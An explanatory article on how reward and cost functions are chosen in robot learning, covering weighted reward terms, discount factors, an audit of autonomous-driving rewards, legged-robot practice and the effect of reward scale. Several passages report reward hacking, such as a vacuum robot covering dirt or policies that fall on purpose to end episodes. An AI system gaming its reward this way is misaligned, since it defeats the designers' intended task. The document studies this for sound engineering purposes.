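# How cost and reward functions are chosen in robot learning

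## What is a cost or reward function, and what does a designer have to choose?

In robot learning, a reward function is a rule that gives the robot a number at each time step. Training adjusts the robot's behaviour to make the sum of those numbers as large as possible. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so training makes its sum as small as possible. A designer specifies how to score what happens, usually by hand, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well, so nobody has to program exactly how the robot swings a leg or closes a gripper. If the function leaves out an effect the designer cares about, that effect has no influence on what the robot learns.

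### The learning loop

The method is called reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) illustrates it with a robot that returns a table tennis ball over a net. At each time step, the robot's sensors supply a state, which consists of the position and velocity of the ball and of the robot's own joints. The robot then performs an action, such as applying torques at its motors. The policy, now usually a neural network, maps states to actions. The action changes the state, the reward function assigns a number to the result, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. In table tennis, the reward could depend on whether the hit succeeds, with a deduction for the energy used. Over many attempts, the algorithm changes the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

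A swing of the bat costs energy now and pays off only when the ball lands, so judging each step by its own reward would teach the robot to stand still. The algorithm therefore maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt, from start to reset). Later rewards often count for less:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second ahead is worth about 61% of the same reward now if γ is 0.99, and about 22% if γ is 0.97. Kober and colleagues point out that the designer has to tune γ by hand, that it often changes what kind of behaviour is best, and that too low a value can make the "optimal" controller unstable. For that reason, they consider discounting often inadmissible in robot control. They think a sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps is often more relevant. Much robot learning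 still uses discounting, including the walking example below.

Using a cost or reward function assumes that one number per step can express a goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single signal (quoted in Abel and Herrmann's 2025 lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*). This remains a hypothesis, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* that a score for a whole run does not necessarily break down into rewards that depend only on the current step.

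### From costs to weighted sums

Optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best commands for a machine, used costs before robot learning used rewards. Both fields look for a policy that optimises an accumulated total. The main difference is that optimal control assumes a model of how the machine responds, while reinforcement learning works from measured experience. According to the machine-learning newsletter Interconnects, early cost functions were formulas that engineers picked to get a certain behaviour out of a control system, and multiplying a cost by minus one turns it into a reward. The same policy then minimises the total cost and maximises the total reward, so Knox and colleagues treat reward design and cost design as the same problem. Other fields use other words for closely related scores, such as "utility" and "fitness".

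The habit of adding up weighted terms also goes back to optimal control, and its standard example is the quadratic cost. Let x be the distance between where the machine is and where it should be, and let u be the control effort, such as a motor torque. The cost at each moment is

c = q·x² + r·u²

where the designer chooses the weights q and r. A large q relative to r produces a controller that corrects errors hard and spends a lot of effort; a large r produces a gentle, slow one. Squaring makes small errors cheap and large errors expensive, and it gives the cost the shape of a smooth bowl with one lowest point. When the machine's response is linear, engineers can then calculate the best controller exactly. Only the ratio of q to r matters to that controller. Doubling both doubles every cost and leaves the ranking of controllers as it was.

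Robot learning kept the weighted sum and dropped the restriction to squares. The general form is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

where each r is a reward term and each w its weight. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, describe this as the form of many practical reward functions. Simulation software builds it in. mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation page of one such toolkit, lists ready-made terms for squared joint torques, squared joint accelerations, abrupt changes in the commanded action and simply not having failed yet; a negative weight turns a term into a penalty. Because the form is a plain sum, the return is also a weighted sum of the totals that the terms accumulate over an episode. The trade between terms takes place over that whole stretch, and a policy can accept high torque in one step for better walking in the next twenty.

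### A worked example: a quadruped on a speed command

*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) gives the full reward function for three small four-legged robots, the Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2. The function has eight terms, and three are enough to show how the arithmetic works.

The main term rewards the robot for moving at the commanded velocity. It uses a tracking kernel, a bell-shaped function that is largest when the error is zero and falls towards zero as the error grows. The kernel is exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the velocity error and σ, the width, is 0.5 m/s. It equals 1 at no error, 0.37 at an error of 0.5 m/s and 0.02 at 1 m/s. For small errors it is nearly 1 − e²/σ², which is the earlier quadratic bowl turned upside down. For large errors it flattens out, whereas a squared penalty keeps growing without limit.

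Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1.0 m/s and the robot walks at 0.75 m/s. Each of its twelve joints exerts 10 N m of torque, and its body is moving up or down at 0.1 m/s.

| Term | Raw value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−0.25²/0.25) = 0.78 | 1.5 | +1.17 |
| Joint torque, squared and summed | 12 × 10² = 1,200 | −0.0002 | −0.24 |
| Vertical speed, squared | 0.1² = 0.01 | −2.0 | −0.02 |

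Vertical speed has the largest weight of the three in magnitude but makes the smallest contribution. Its weight is ten thousand times that of torque, yet the torque penalty is twelve times the vertical speed penalty. A weight multiplies a raw quantity in that quantity's own units, so it cannot be read as a measure of importance. If the designer recorded torque in kilonewton metres, the weight would have to be −200 to leave the reward unchanged. The ANYmal robots in the same paper are heavier and have a torque weight of −0.00001, a twentieth of the Unitree figure. At 40 N m per joint, the Unitree weight would give them a torque penalty of 3.84 per step, far larger than any other term, while their own weight gives 0.19.

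A term's contribution to the total is a better guide to its importance than its weight, but it can also be misleading. The vertical term is small here because the robot is hardly bouncing. At a vertical speed of 0.4 m/s, the penalty would be 0.32, which is larger than the torque penalty. Learning depends on how much the total changes when the behaviour changes. Speeding up from 0.75 to 1.0 m/s would add 0.33 to the tracking term. If nothing else changes, this raises the total reward until the torque needed reaches about 15 N m at each joint, where the extra torque penalty cancels the gain. The weights set this trade-off between speed and torque, whether or not the designer considered it.

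These figures are rates per second. Sabatini and colleagues trained their robots in the simulation software Isaac Lab, which multiplies each weight by the length of the time step, according to its reference page, *omni.isaac.lab.managers*. With steps of 0.02 s, the three contributions become 0.023, −0.0048 and −0.0004, in the same proportions as before. mjlab also does this by default, so an episode's total reward is about the same when simulated at 200 steps a second as at 50.

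### Task metric and training reward

The three terms add up to about 0.91, but this total doesn't measure how well the robot walks. A buyer would ask for a task metric, such as the average speed error or the share of runs without a fall. Knox and colleagues distinguish a performance metric, which ranks policies by what the designer wants, from the reward, which the algorithm receives during training. They also separate true reward, which measures desired outcomes, from shaping reward, which guides the robot towards behaviour that the designer expects to help. They think the return from the true reward should, where possible, equal the main metric for judging the finished policy.

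The quadruped reward mixes the two kinds. Velocity tracking measures an outcome, while a small bonus for the time each foot spends in the air is a hint about how to walk. The torque penalty could be either, depending on whether the designer cares about battery life or only wants smoother motion. Knox and colleagues admit that the boundary is not always clear.

A robot can earn a high return without behaving well. Sabatini and colleagues found that high final rewards did not always mean natural movement on some tasks, notably walking with the Unitree G1 humanoid, even though the G1's reward includes penalties for joints that stray from a default posture. They suggest that the reward may need revising. Because they compared learning algorithms using reward curves, their main result shows only that one algorithm can match another in return.

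### The choices

Among their checks for reward functions, Knox and colleagues ask whether a publication reports the reward function, the termination conditions, the discount factor and the length of the time step. With a weighted sum, the reward function itself breaks down further, and the designer has six things to settle:

- which terms to include
- the functional form of each term
- the weights
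- the rules that end an episode
- the discount factor
- the time step

The form of a reward function can matter even when the goal is fixed. Ishihara and colleagues at Sony wrote five rewards for teaching a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up from a random pose. All five had the same target pose and the same penalty of −1 for falling down. They differed in how they scored the distance from the target pose: at the last step only, at every step, through an exponential, as a small penalty, or by the improvement since the previous step. None of the five trained policies reached the target, though the one rewarded for improvement came closest. This is fair evidence that several sensible-looking formulas for one goal can all fail, but weak evidence about how hard the task is, because the team was promoting a method that doesn't use reward functions and does not claim that no reward could work.

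The rules for ending an episode affect which behavior earns the most reward. Suppose the reward consisted only of the three terms in the table, and the quadruped stood still under the 1.0 m/s command while its joints held 10 N m. It would gain about 0.03 for tracking and lose 0.24 to torque. If it could do no better, every further step would lower its return, so it would get a higher return by falling over to end the episode. The published reward avoids this because it also gives up to 0.75 for matching the commanded turning rate. A robot that stands still under a command to go straight earns all of that, for a net reward of about 0.54, so it gains by staying upright. A designer can also add a penalty for failure. The humanoids in Sabatini and colleagues' paper have one with a weight of −200, which comes to −4 after multiplication by the time step.

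The designer also has to decide whether a time limit is part of the task or an artificial cutoff. mjlab supports both. If the limit is part of the task, reward after it counts for nothing, but at an artificial cutoff the algorithm estimates the reward the robot would have received by continuing. Sabatini and colleagues warn that treating a cutoff as a failure biases the algorithm's estimates of future reward.

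A designer who changes the time step also has to adjust the discount factor to keep the same weight on future rewards. With a γ of 0.99, a reward one second ahead is worth 61% of an immediate reward at 50 steps a second, but only 13% at 200. To keep the weight at 61% at 200 steps a second, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.9975. Multiplying rewards by the time step doesn't correct this difference.

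Three difficulties recur across these choices. The scale of the reward can determine whether an algorithm learns well, even when rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged. Informative reward can be so scarce that a robot trying random actions almost never receives any. Finally, the terms measure different kinds of quantities, so no physical law determines how many newton metres of torque an extra 0.1 m/s of speed is worth.

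## What have surveys found about how robot rewards are chosen?

Surveys of robot learning describe reward design as manual work in which a designer writes a formula, trains a robot with it, looks at the result and changes the formula. Most of these surveys rely on selected examples and their writers' own experience, so they can show which difficulties occur but not how often. Knox and colleagues went further in their survey of autonomous driving by examining published reward functions one at a time and counting the faults.

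### Difficulties that broad surveys describe

Kober and colleagues focused on results from physical robots and sorted the literature by learning method. They did not tabulate reward functions, but their section "Curse of Goal Specification" discusses a few cases. They think people often underestimate how hard it is to specify a reward, because it looks much simpler than programming the behaviour itself.

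A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing returns, so it learns nothing if every attempt earns the same return. If a table tennis robot were rewarded only for winning a match, an untrained robot would receive the reward so rarely that it might never succeed within its working life. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards. They also consider side effects, since hitting the ball very hard may score well but damage the arm. They may also penalise rapid changes in the motor commands, because simplified models of a robot describe fast, jerky motion badly.

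Intermediate rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. In ball paddling, a robot bounces a ball on a racket. Kober and colleagues point out that if the reward depends on how close the ball comes to a target height, many policies would just lift the racket with the ball resting on it, and small changes to such a policy would not improve its return.

The algorithm may not be able to use the plainest statement of a goal. For a robot playing ball-in-a-cup, the natural reward is 1 if the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise. To make the task learnable, researchers replaced this with the distance between ball and cup plus information about direction. The designer of Crusher, an outdoor vehicle, wanted to minimise travel time and risk, but the vehicle's planner worked on a grid of map cells, each with a cost. The designer therefore had to convert terrain features into cell costs. The conversion took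 care, but Kober and colleagues report that the result looked remarkably human. They describe a trade-off in which a simpler reward often makes the learning problem harder.

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, attribute the difficulty of reward design mainly to four problems:

- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward without doing the task. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up.
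- Reward shaping: the same numbers have to define the goal and guide the robot towards it, and designers struggle to balance the two.
- Infinite rewards: some events, such as the death of a patient in a cancer-treatment problem, are unacceptable at any price. An infinite penalty breaks standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one.
- Multi-objective trade-offs: the designer has to add up several signals without knowing the right exchange rate, and so has to try out different weights.

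This list opens a survey of methods that learn from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Wirth and colleagues use it to explain why such methods are worth having, and did not derive it by counting failures in papers. Driving research offers examples of all four problems, and someone has counted the failures in papers from that field.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. The 19 included all 13 papers they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus six from respected venues more focused on driving. They chose ten of the 19 for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the researchers for missing details. The sample is small and not random, so its percentages do not estimate rates for robotics as a whole. But it covers what leading venues had published on one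 application, so a fault found throughout the sample is unlikely to be one group's mistake.

They applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving, with no assurance that this is safe | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
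| 2. Mismatched preferences | The reward ranks two runs in the opposite order from people | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | The reward favours risks that people would refuse | 9 of 9, including one for a racing game |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained policy has a bad habit that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term | 10 of 10, on a subjective reading |
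| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the policy performed well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete specification | The paper omits the reward function, ending rules, discount factor or time step | 9 of 10 papers |

The 13 papers with shaping rewarded the car for overtaking or keeping its distance from other vehicles, or penalised it for changing lanes, leaving the lane centre or not steering straight. Whether two more papers used shaping was debatable, and four used none. Shaping terms like these describe habits that often go with good driving but can be wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

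Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping could change which policy is best. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two, on the racing game, reported that the car missed the fastest line partly because the reward held it to the centre of the track (the mild loophole in the table).

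#### Crashing and parking

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a run in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They presumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could score both runs for nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the run with the crash a higher return than the parked run.

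The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, is an example of this. According to Knox and colleagues, it adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car is entirely in the opposite lane, and 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is scaled from 0 to 1. The largest collision penalty therefore cancels only 0.02 mm of progress. Suppose a car is wrecked in a crash at 60 km/h, halfway along a 1 km route and entirely in the opposite lane. It earns 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501, while the parked car earns 0.

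Failing this check means that a car that cannot yet drive safely can earn more by setting out and crashing than by staying put. It does not mean that a trained car will try to crash, because a completed trip earns 1,003 under the same formula and the best policy is still to arrive safely.

The effect of a crash penalty depends on the size of the other rewards. Two of the other reward functions deduct 10 for a collision. In the first, for driving through a roundabout, a car at 5 m/s, the speed that earns the most reward, gets 4.9 every tenth of a second, so it makes up for a crash with about 0.2 seconds of driving. In the second, for crossing an intersection, reaching the far side adds 1, so a crash cancels about ten successful crossings. Both teams faced the infinite-reward problem that Wirth and colleagues describe, but of the two reward functions, only the roundabout one ranks the crash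 above parking.

The third check accounts for the fact that most trips do not end in a crash. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before parking would earn a higher expected return, and compared the result with crash rates for American drivers. As the worst human case, they used the rate of police-reported collisions among 16- and 17-year-olds, multiplied by 37 to allow for drunkenness. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed that often would still score higher than a parked one. Under the strictest function, this would be true even at about 2,000 times that rate.

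One of the nine reward functions comes from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight rank the crash above parking, and all eight are still more lenient than the drunk-teenager standard. The calculations also rely on guesses about route lengths and speeds, and they leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. The seven failing functions would probably have failed with discounting too, because it shrinks a late crash penalty more than the earlier driving rewards.

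Designers can have a practical reason to penalize crashes lightly. If the collision penalty is very high from the start, a car that cannot drive yet may learn to stand still and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but don't think it justifies a low penalty in the final reward. A designer could begin with a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

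#### What the formulas leave out

Knox and colleagues listed eight outcomes that a driving reward should probably cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Each of the ten reward functions lacked at least one. The researchers call this exercise highly subjective, since a penalty on acceleration could count as a rough measure of both fuel use and comfort.

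Even an obvious outcome can be hard to turn into a reward term. Suppose a taxi is rewarded for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. A progress term would have to reflect what being dropped off at each point is worth to the passenger, which depends on the purpose of the trip.

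Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their reward. All eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or replaced terms by hand until the algorithm learned a policy they were satisfied with. This tuning may also explain why the audit found no blatant loopholes, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles to collect reward would change the formula before publishing it.

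Only one of the ten papers specified its problem in full, and Knox and colleagues had to ask for the missing details of the other nine. A reader who has only the paper often cannot repeat the kind of arithmetic that revealed the crash rankings.

### Legged robots

In *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on four-legged robots and its extension to two-legged ones. Their review is a guide for researchers new to the field, so it describes common practice without counting faults. They write that designers have no general set of rules for defining the components of a reward. Ishihara and colleagues similarly write that they know of no systematic procedure for tuning either the weights or the functions.

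Common practice nevertheless has a recognisable shape. Ha and colleagues list 11 physical quantities that often go into rewards for four-legged robots:

- errors in horizontal velocity and turning rate
- vertical speed, roll and pitch rates, and tilt of the body
- joint velocities, accelerations, torques and mechanical power
- two measures of how abruptly the commanded action changes

The two errors at the top measure whether the robot follows its command, and the other nine concern how it moves and how much effort that takes.

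Many reward terms exist to suppress a particular unwanted behaviour. Designers penalise joint acceleration to prevent jitter, reward the time feet spend in the air to prevent dragging, and penalise hard foot impacts to prevent stomping. Ha and colleagues report that without such terms, a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward often learns to oscillate its joints at high frequency and glide along, which works in the simulator but would fail on a real machine. They describe balancing the task terms against these corrective terms as laborious.

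Some designers seem to start from other people's weights. Sabatini and colleagues' quadruped reward, the worked example earlier, has a weight of −2.0 on squared vertical speed. So do the rewards in *HORIZON* (2026), which trains walking robots in stages, and *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), which studies a large set of computer-generated robot bodies. The last two also share a weight of 0.05 on the penalty for rolling and pitching. Three teams tuning independently would be unlikely to arrive at the same round numbers. Shared code is a plausible source, since Ha and colleagues note that most recent work on legged robots builds on one open-source codebase, but none of the three papers is evidence of how the original values were chosen.

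#### How much changes from one skill to the next

One team trained Cassie, a human-sized, two-legged robot, to walk, run and jump, and reported the reward weights for each skill. The reward has 12 terms, each between 0 and 1. Each skill has one set of weights for the first stage of training and another for the later stages, which makes 72 weights in total. Of these, 24 differ from a common default value, which the team takes as a sign that the tuning was fairly streamlined.

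However, 11 of the 12 terms in the same 72 entries needed a different weight at least once, and only the torque term kept its default throughout. The team also divides every weight by the total, so changing one weight alters the share of all the others. The count covers one robot and one research group, and leaves out any values the team tried and discarded.

The team first gave the largest share of the reward to imitating an example motion, then shifted weight towards carrying out the command. They started with low weights on smooth movement, because heavy smoothing early on can make a robot too cautious to learn the skill. Adjusting the weights was not enough, because Cassie could collect part of the reward by standing still. The team therefore also ended an episode when the feet strayed too far from the example motion or the body strayed too far from its commanded position.

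*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* had to change much less, using one set of reward terms and coefficients for all its robot bodies. It averaged the joint and foot terms so that a robot with more legs would not automatically receive a larger penalty. The same coefficients worked for every body, but the paper changed four of them for humanoids to improve their walking style. It also increased every penalty gradually from zero during training, much as Knox and colleagues suggest for collisions, and reports that this made the exact coefficients less critical. All these robots had the same kind of task, following a velocity command, whereas Cassie's skills ranged from walking to jumping. A reward may therefore carry over more easily to a new body than to a new skill, but two projects with different methods are not enough evidence to establish this.

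### Newer surveys and the missing count

Recent surveys have paid more attention to rewards that a computer learns or generates. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) classify methods by where the reward comes from, what drives the learning and what kind of feedback the method uses. Their survey covers reinforcement learning in general, including language models. It has one paragraph on hand-written rewards, with the example of a simulated walker whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty on control effort. They warn that designing rewards by hand takes a lot of work and can lead to reward hacking, but they do not examine how designers choose the terms. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) classifies 114 methods for evaluating robot behaviour with large pretrained models.

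*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step procedure for choosing reward terms and weights, starting from a description of the task in ordinary language. The designer first breaks the task into fundamental objectives and finds measurable outcomes for them. An algorithm then uses a diagram of which outcomes cause which to select some of those outcomes as reward terms. Finally, the designer answers questions about which of two runs is better, and the answers determine the weights. This procedure replaces the open-ended adjustment that all eight driving teams described, but it is a proposed method and does not show what most designers do.

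A search for a systematic count of reward terms across robot papers found none. Individual papers do report their own totals:

| Robot or task | Number of reward terms |
|---|---|
| Driving, in most of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely | 3 to 5 |
| Unitree quadrupeds, Sabatini and colleagues | 8 |
| Cassie, two legs | 12 |
| Legged robot, *HORIZON* | 14 |
| ANYmal-D, four legs | 14 |
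| GR-1, humanoid | 16 |

The ANYmal-D and GR-1 totals come from *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025). The paper sorts the terms into task, regulation and style, and gives the humanoid an extra penalty to keep its arms near their default position. Once the team had a working controller, they added penalties on joint motion while the robot stands, to make the policy transfer better to the real robot. Projects also divide terms differently, and one may use a single joint penalty where another penalizes hips and knees separately. The totals suggest that rewards for legged robots have more terms than rewards for driving, but they are not a measured average for either.

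### From cars to arms and legs

People seem to design rewards for other robots much as they do for driving. Ha and colleagues describe an engineer defining each component and tuning each weight for legged robots. Knox and colleagues suspected from informal conversations that trial and error was common far beyond driving, and a later poll of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues is consistent with that. A designer with 14 terms instead of four has more weights to adjust and will leave more combinations untried.

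Reward shaping, such as the bonus for time with the feet in the air, is probably at least as common for legged robots as for self-driving cars. It may be less risky for legged robots in one respect, since a designer can notice an ugly gait within seconds of watching a robot walk, while a rare type of collision may never show up during testing. But no one appears to have reviewed a set of locomotion papers to check whether the shaping changes which policy is best.

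The crash rankings apply less directly to legged robots. For a quadruped, the equivalent test compares walking for half an episode and then falling with standing still throughout. Using only the terms worked out earlier, the Unitree robot earns about 1.66 per second while walking straight at 0.75 m/s and about 0.54 per second while standing under the same command. In a 20-second episode, it would get about 33 for walking throughout, 17 for falling at the halfway point and 11 for standing still. Walking and then falling therefore scores higher than standing still, just as crashing scores higher than parking in seven of the driving rewards. For a small robot in a simulator, this may be what the designer wants, because falls do no damage and the robot has to try walking in order to learn it. For a heavy humanoid near people, it would be a serious fault. The check therefore only works where people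 agree on which run is worse.

*Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated tasks for robots in space, rewards a robot arm for a sequence of subgoals, such as approaching a target, turning the gripper the right way and interacting with the object, and adds penalties for unsafe or inefficient behaviour. It acknowledges that reward engineering is "often subjective", and it puts each task's reward in a single function that other researchers can replace. Most of the sequence is shaping, since approaching and turning are only steps towards a result. Whether picking up an object and dropping it halfway is worse than leaving it alone depends on whether the object is a rock or a glass instrument, and a reward for reaching subgoals doesn't account for that difference unless the designer adds a term for it.

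## How does the numerical scale of a reward affect learning?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The scaling can still determine whether a neural network finds that policy, because learning algorithms have fixed settings that suit only rewards of a certain size.

The first claim follows from the definition of the return. If a designer multiplies every reward by k, then

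kR₀ + γkR₁ + γ²kR₂ + … = k(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

and every policy's expected return becomes k times what it was. With k = 100, policies that scored 30 and 20 now score 3,000 and 2,000, and the first is still better. The multiplier has to be positive, since a negative one reverses the ranking, and it has to apply to every term. Changing a single weight alters the trade-off between terms and produces a different reward function.

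### Larger numbers inside a neural network

Most robot-learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the return the robot can expect from its current state. The algorithm compares what happened with this estimate to work out which actions turned out better than expected. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and target values computed from the rewards.

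Suppose the critic's estimate starts near 0 and the target is 2, so the squared error is about 4. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 100, the target becomes 200 and the squared error about 40,000. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the network, starts out about 100 times as large. A learning rate that worked before may now make the critic overshoot. Dividing the rewards by 100 instead shrinks the gradient, so each update barely changes the critic's estimate.

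Large rewards can also slow learning, because many training programs limit the size of each update. The popular optimiser Adam divides gradients by their recent size, and Sabatini and colleagues also cap the overall gradient at 1.0. If the reward is multiplied by 100, the critic's estimates change about as fast as before but have to change 100 times as much.

Sabatini and colleagues set another limit of this kind in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for legged robots. They clip the critic's training with a range of 0.2. In common implementations, this means that moving an estimate by more than about 0.2 in one round of training does not reduce the critic's loss any further. The three terms of the quadruped example earned about 0.018 per step. With a γ of 0.99, a robot that kept this up would have a value of 0.018/(1 − 0.99), or about 1.8, which the critic could reach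 in nine rounds. With rewards 100 times larger, it would need about 900 rounds, but the training runs lasted 800. These figures are rough because real critics can overshoot the limit.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested reward scale by multiplying all rewards by a constant before training DDPG, an algorithm then common for simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. The effect of other multipliers varied from one simulated robot to the next, and it changed when the team added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. They took this as a sign that the effect comes from deep networks and gradient-based training.

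Researchers at the time often multiplied rewards by 0.1 for DDPG. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) tested this on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and found no improvement. Neither result suggests that one multiplier is best in all cases. Henderson and colleagues also ran only five random seeds per setting, which can be too few. In the same paper, they split ten runs of another algorithm, all with identical settings, into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

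### The balance with exploration

Some algorithms add a bonus of their own to the reward, and multiplying the rewards does not multiply this bonus. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced, pays the robot for acting unpredictably so that it keeps exploring. At each step it maximises

r + αH

where H is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choice of action is, and α is a setting called the temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that dividing the rewards by α has the same effect as including it, so only the ratio of reward to temperature matters. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) likewise describes the temperature as the reward scale of the entropy bonus. Doubling the rewards at a fixed temperature therefore halves the relative weight of exploration.

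Suppose a robot can choose between two actions, one worth 1 in future return and the other worth 0. The ideal SAC policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α). With α fixed at 1, the scale of the rewards determines how often it picks the better action:

| Rewards multiplied by | Chance of picking the better action |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

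Haarnoja and colleagues found that when rewards were too small, the policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, stayed nearly random and made little use of them. When the rewards were too large, the policy soon became nearly deterministic and no longer explored enough.

Modern versions of SAC usually adjust the temperature, α, automatically, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The designer chooses a target entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the policy is too predictable and lowers it when the policy is too random. If the rewards double, α can double too, which restores the balance between reward and entropy. Sabatini and colleagues found that automatic adjustment made training more stable and improved final performance.

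Fixed limits on the temperature can make learning depend on the scale of the rewards again. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines, keeps the temperature α at or above 0.018. Dividing all the rewards in that system by 100 would make this minimum 100 times as large relative to the rewards.

PPO often includes an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient, which Sabatini and colleagues set to 0.005 for their quadrupeds. Many versions of PPO also rescale the policy's learning signal to a standard size. This largely removes the effect of reward scale on exploration, but the critic still has to fit values at the original scale.

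### Adding a constant

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the ranking of policies if every episode lasts the same number of steps. Over T steps, each policy's undiscounted return rises by cT. Discounting changes the size of the increase, but it is still equal for all policies. If a policy can end the episode early, the constant changes the return of long episodes more than that of short ones, which can change the ranking.

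Suppose a robot pays a cost of 1 for each of 100 steps, perhaps for energy, and a one-off penalty of 50 for falling, which ends the episode. A robot that stays up for the whole episode scores −100. A robot that falls on the first step scores −50, so falling at once is the better choice. The result depends on the constant and on the discount factor:

| Rewards | Stays up for 100 steps | Falls on the first step | Better choice |
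|---|---|---|---|
| As stated, no discounting | −100 | −50 | Falling |
| As stated, γ = 0.99 | −63 | −50 | Falling |
| As stated, γ = 0.97 | −32 | −50 | Staying up |
| 1 added to every reward, no discounting | 0 | −49 | Staying up |

Sabatini and colleagues used the same reward functions for PPO and SAC, with a γ of 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for SAC. Their rewards differ from those in this example, but the table shows that two algorithms can have different best policies under the same rewards.

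*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), a workflow for training humanoid robots, calls a policy like this "suicidal" and lists as a symptom an average episode length that collapses to nearly zero. The immediate remedy is to increase the penalty for falling. However, a fixed penalty works everywhere only if it is worse than the expected return from every state in which the robot could fall, and those returns shift during training.

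Their alternative replaces the fixed penalty for a fall with one based on the critic's estimate. When an episode ends, the algorithm adds the critic's estimate of the return that the robot would have earned by continuing. It then subtracts 5 for a bad ending, such as a fall, or adds 5 for a good one, such as reaching a goal, and makes no further change for a time limit. In the example with a γ of 0.99, a fall at the start would score about −63 − 5 = −68, which is worse than staying up. Zhao and colleagues compared the method with a hand-tuned penalty by teaching a Booster T1 humanoid to stand up. Over five seeds, it led to fewer bad endings and much less variation between runs. The value of 5 worked for all their tasks. The method relies on the critic, though, so a poor estimate can feed back into the critic's own training targets.

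When rewards are mostly positive, ending an episode acts as a large penalty because the robot loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured this effect with a simulated humanoid. In one version of the task, a fall ended the episode. In the other, the robot received a penalty of 10, returned to its starting position and continued collecting reward. They trained a policy with SAC in each version, then ran both policies for 10,000 steps in the second version. The policy trained in the first version fell 1.4 times on average, and the policy trained in the second fell 163.5 times. The second policy still collected more reward per step, 8.01 against 6.16, even after the penalties for falling were subtracted.

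Raising the penalty for a fall can sometimes make a robot more cautious with almost no loss of other reward. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, the SAC humanoid's falls dropped from 215 to 2.2, while its reward per step, excluding the penalty, fell only from 7.64 to 7.61. The same change did not help DDPG on the Ant robot, where resets rose from 21 to 29 and reward per step dropped from 7.13 to 4.60.

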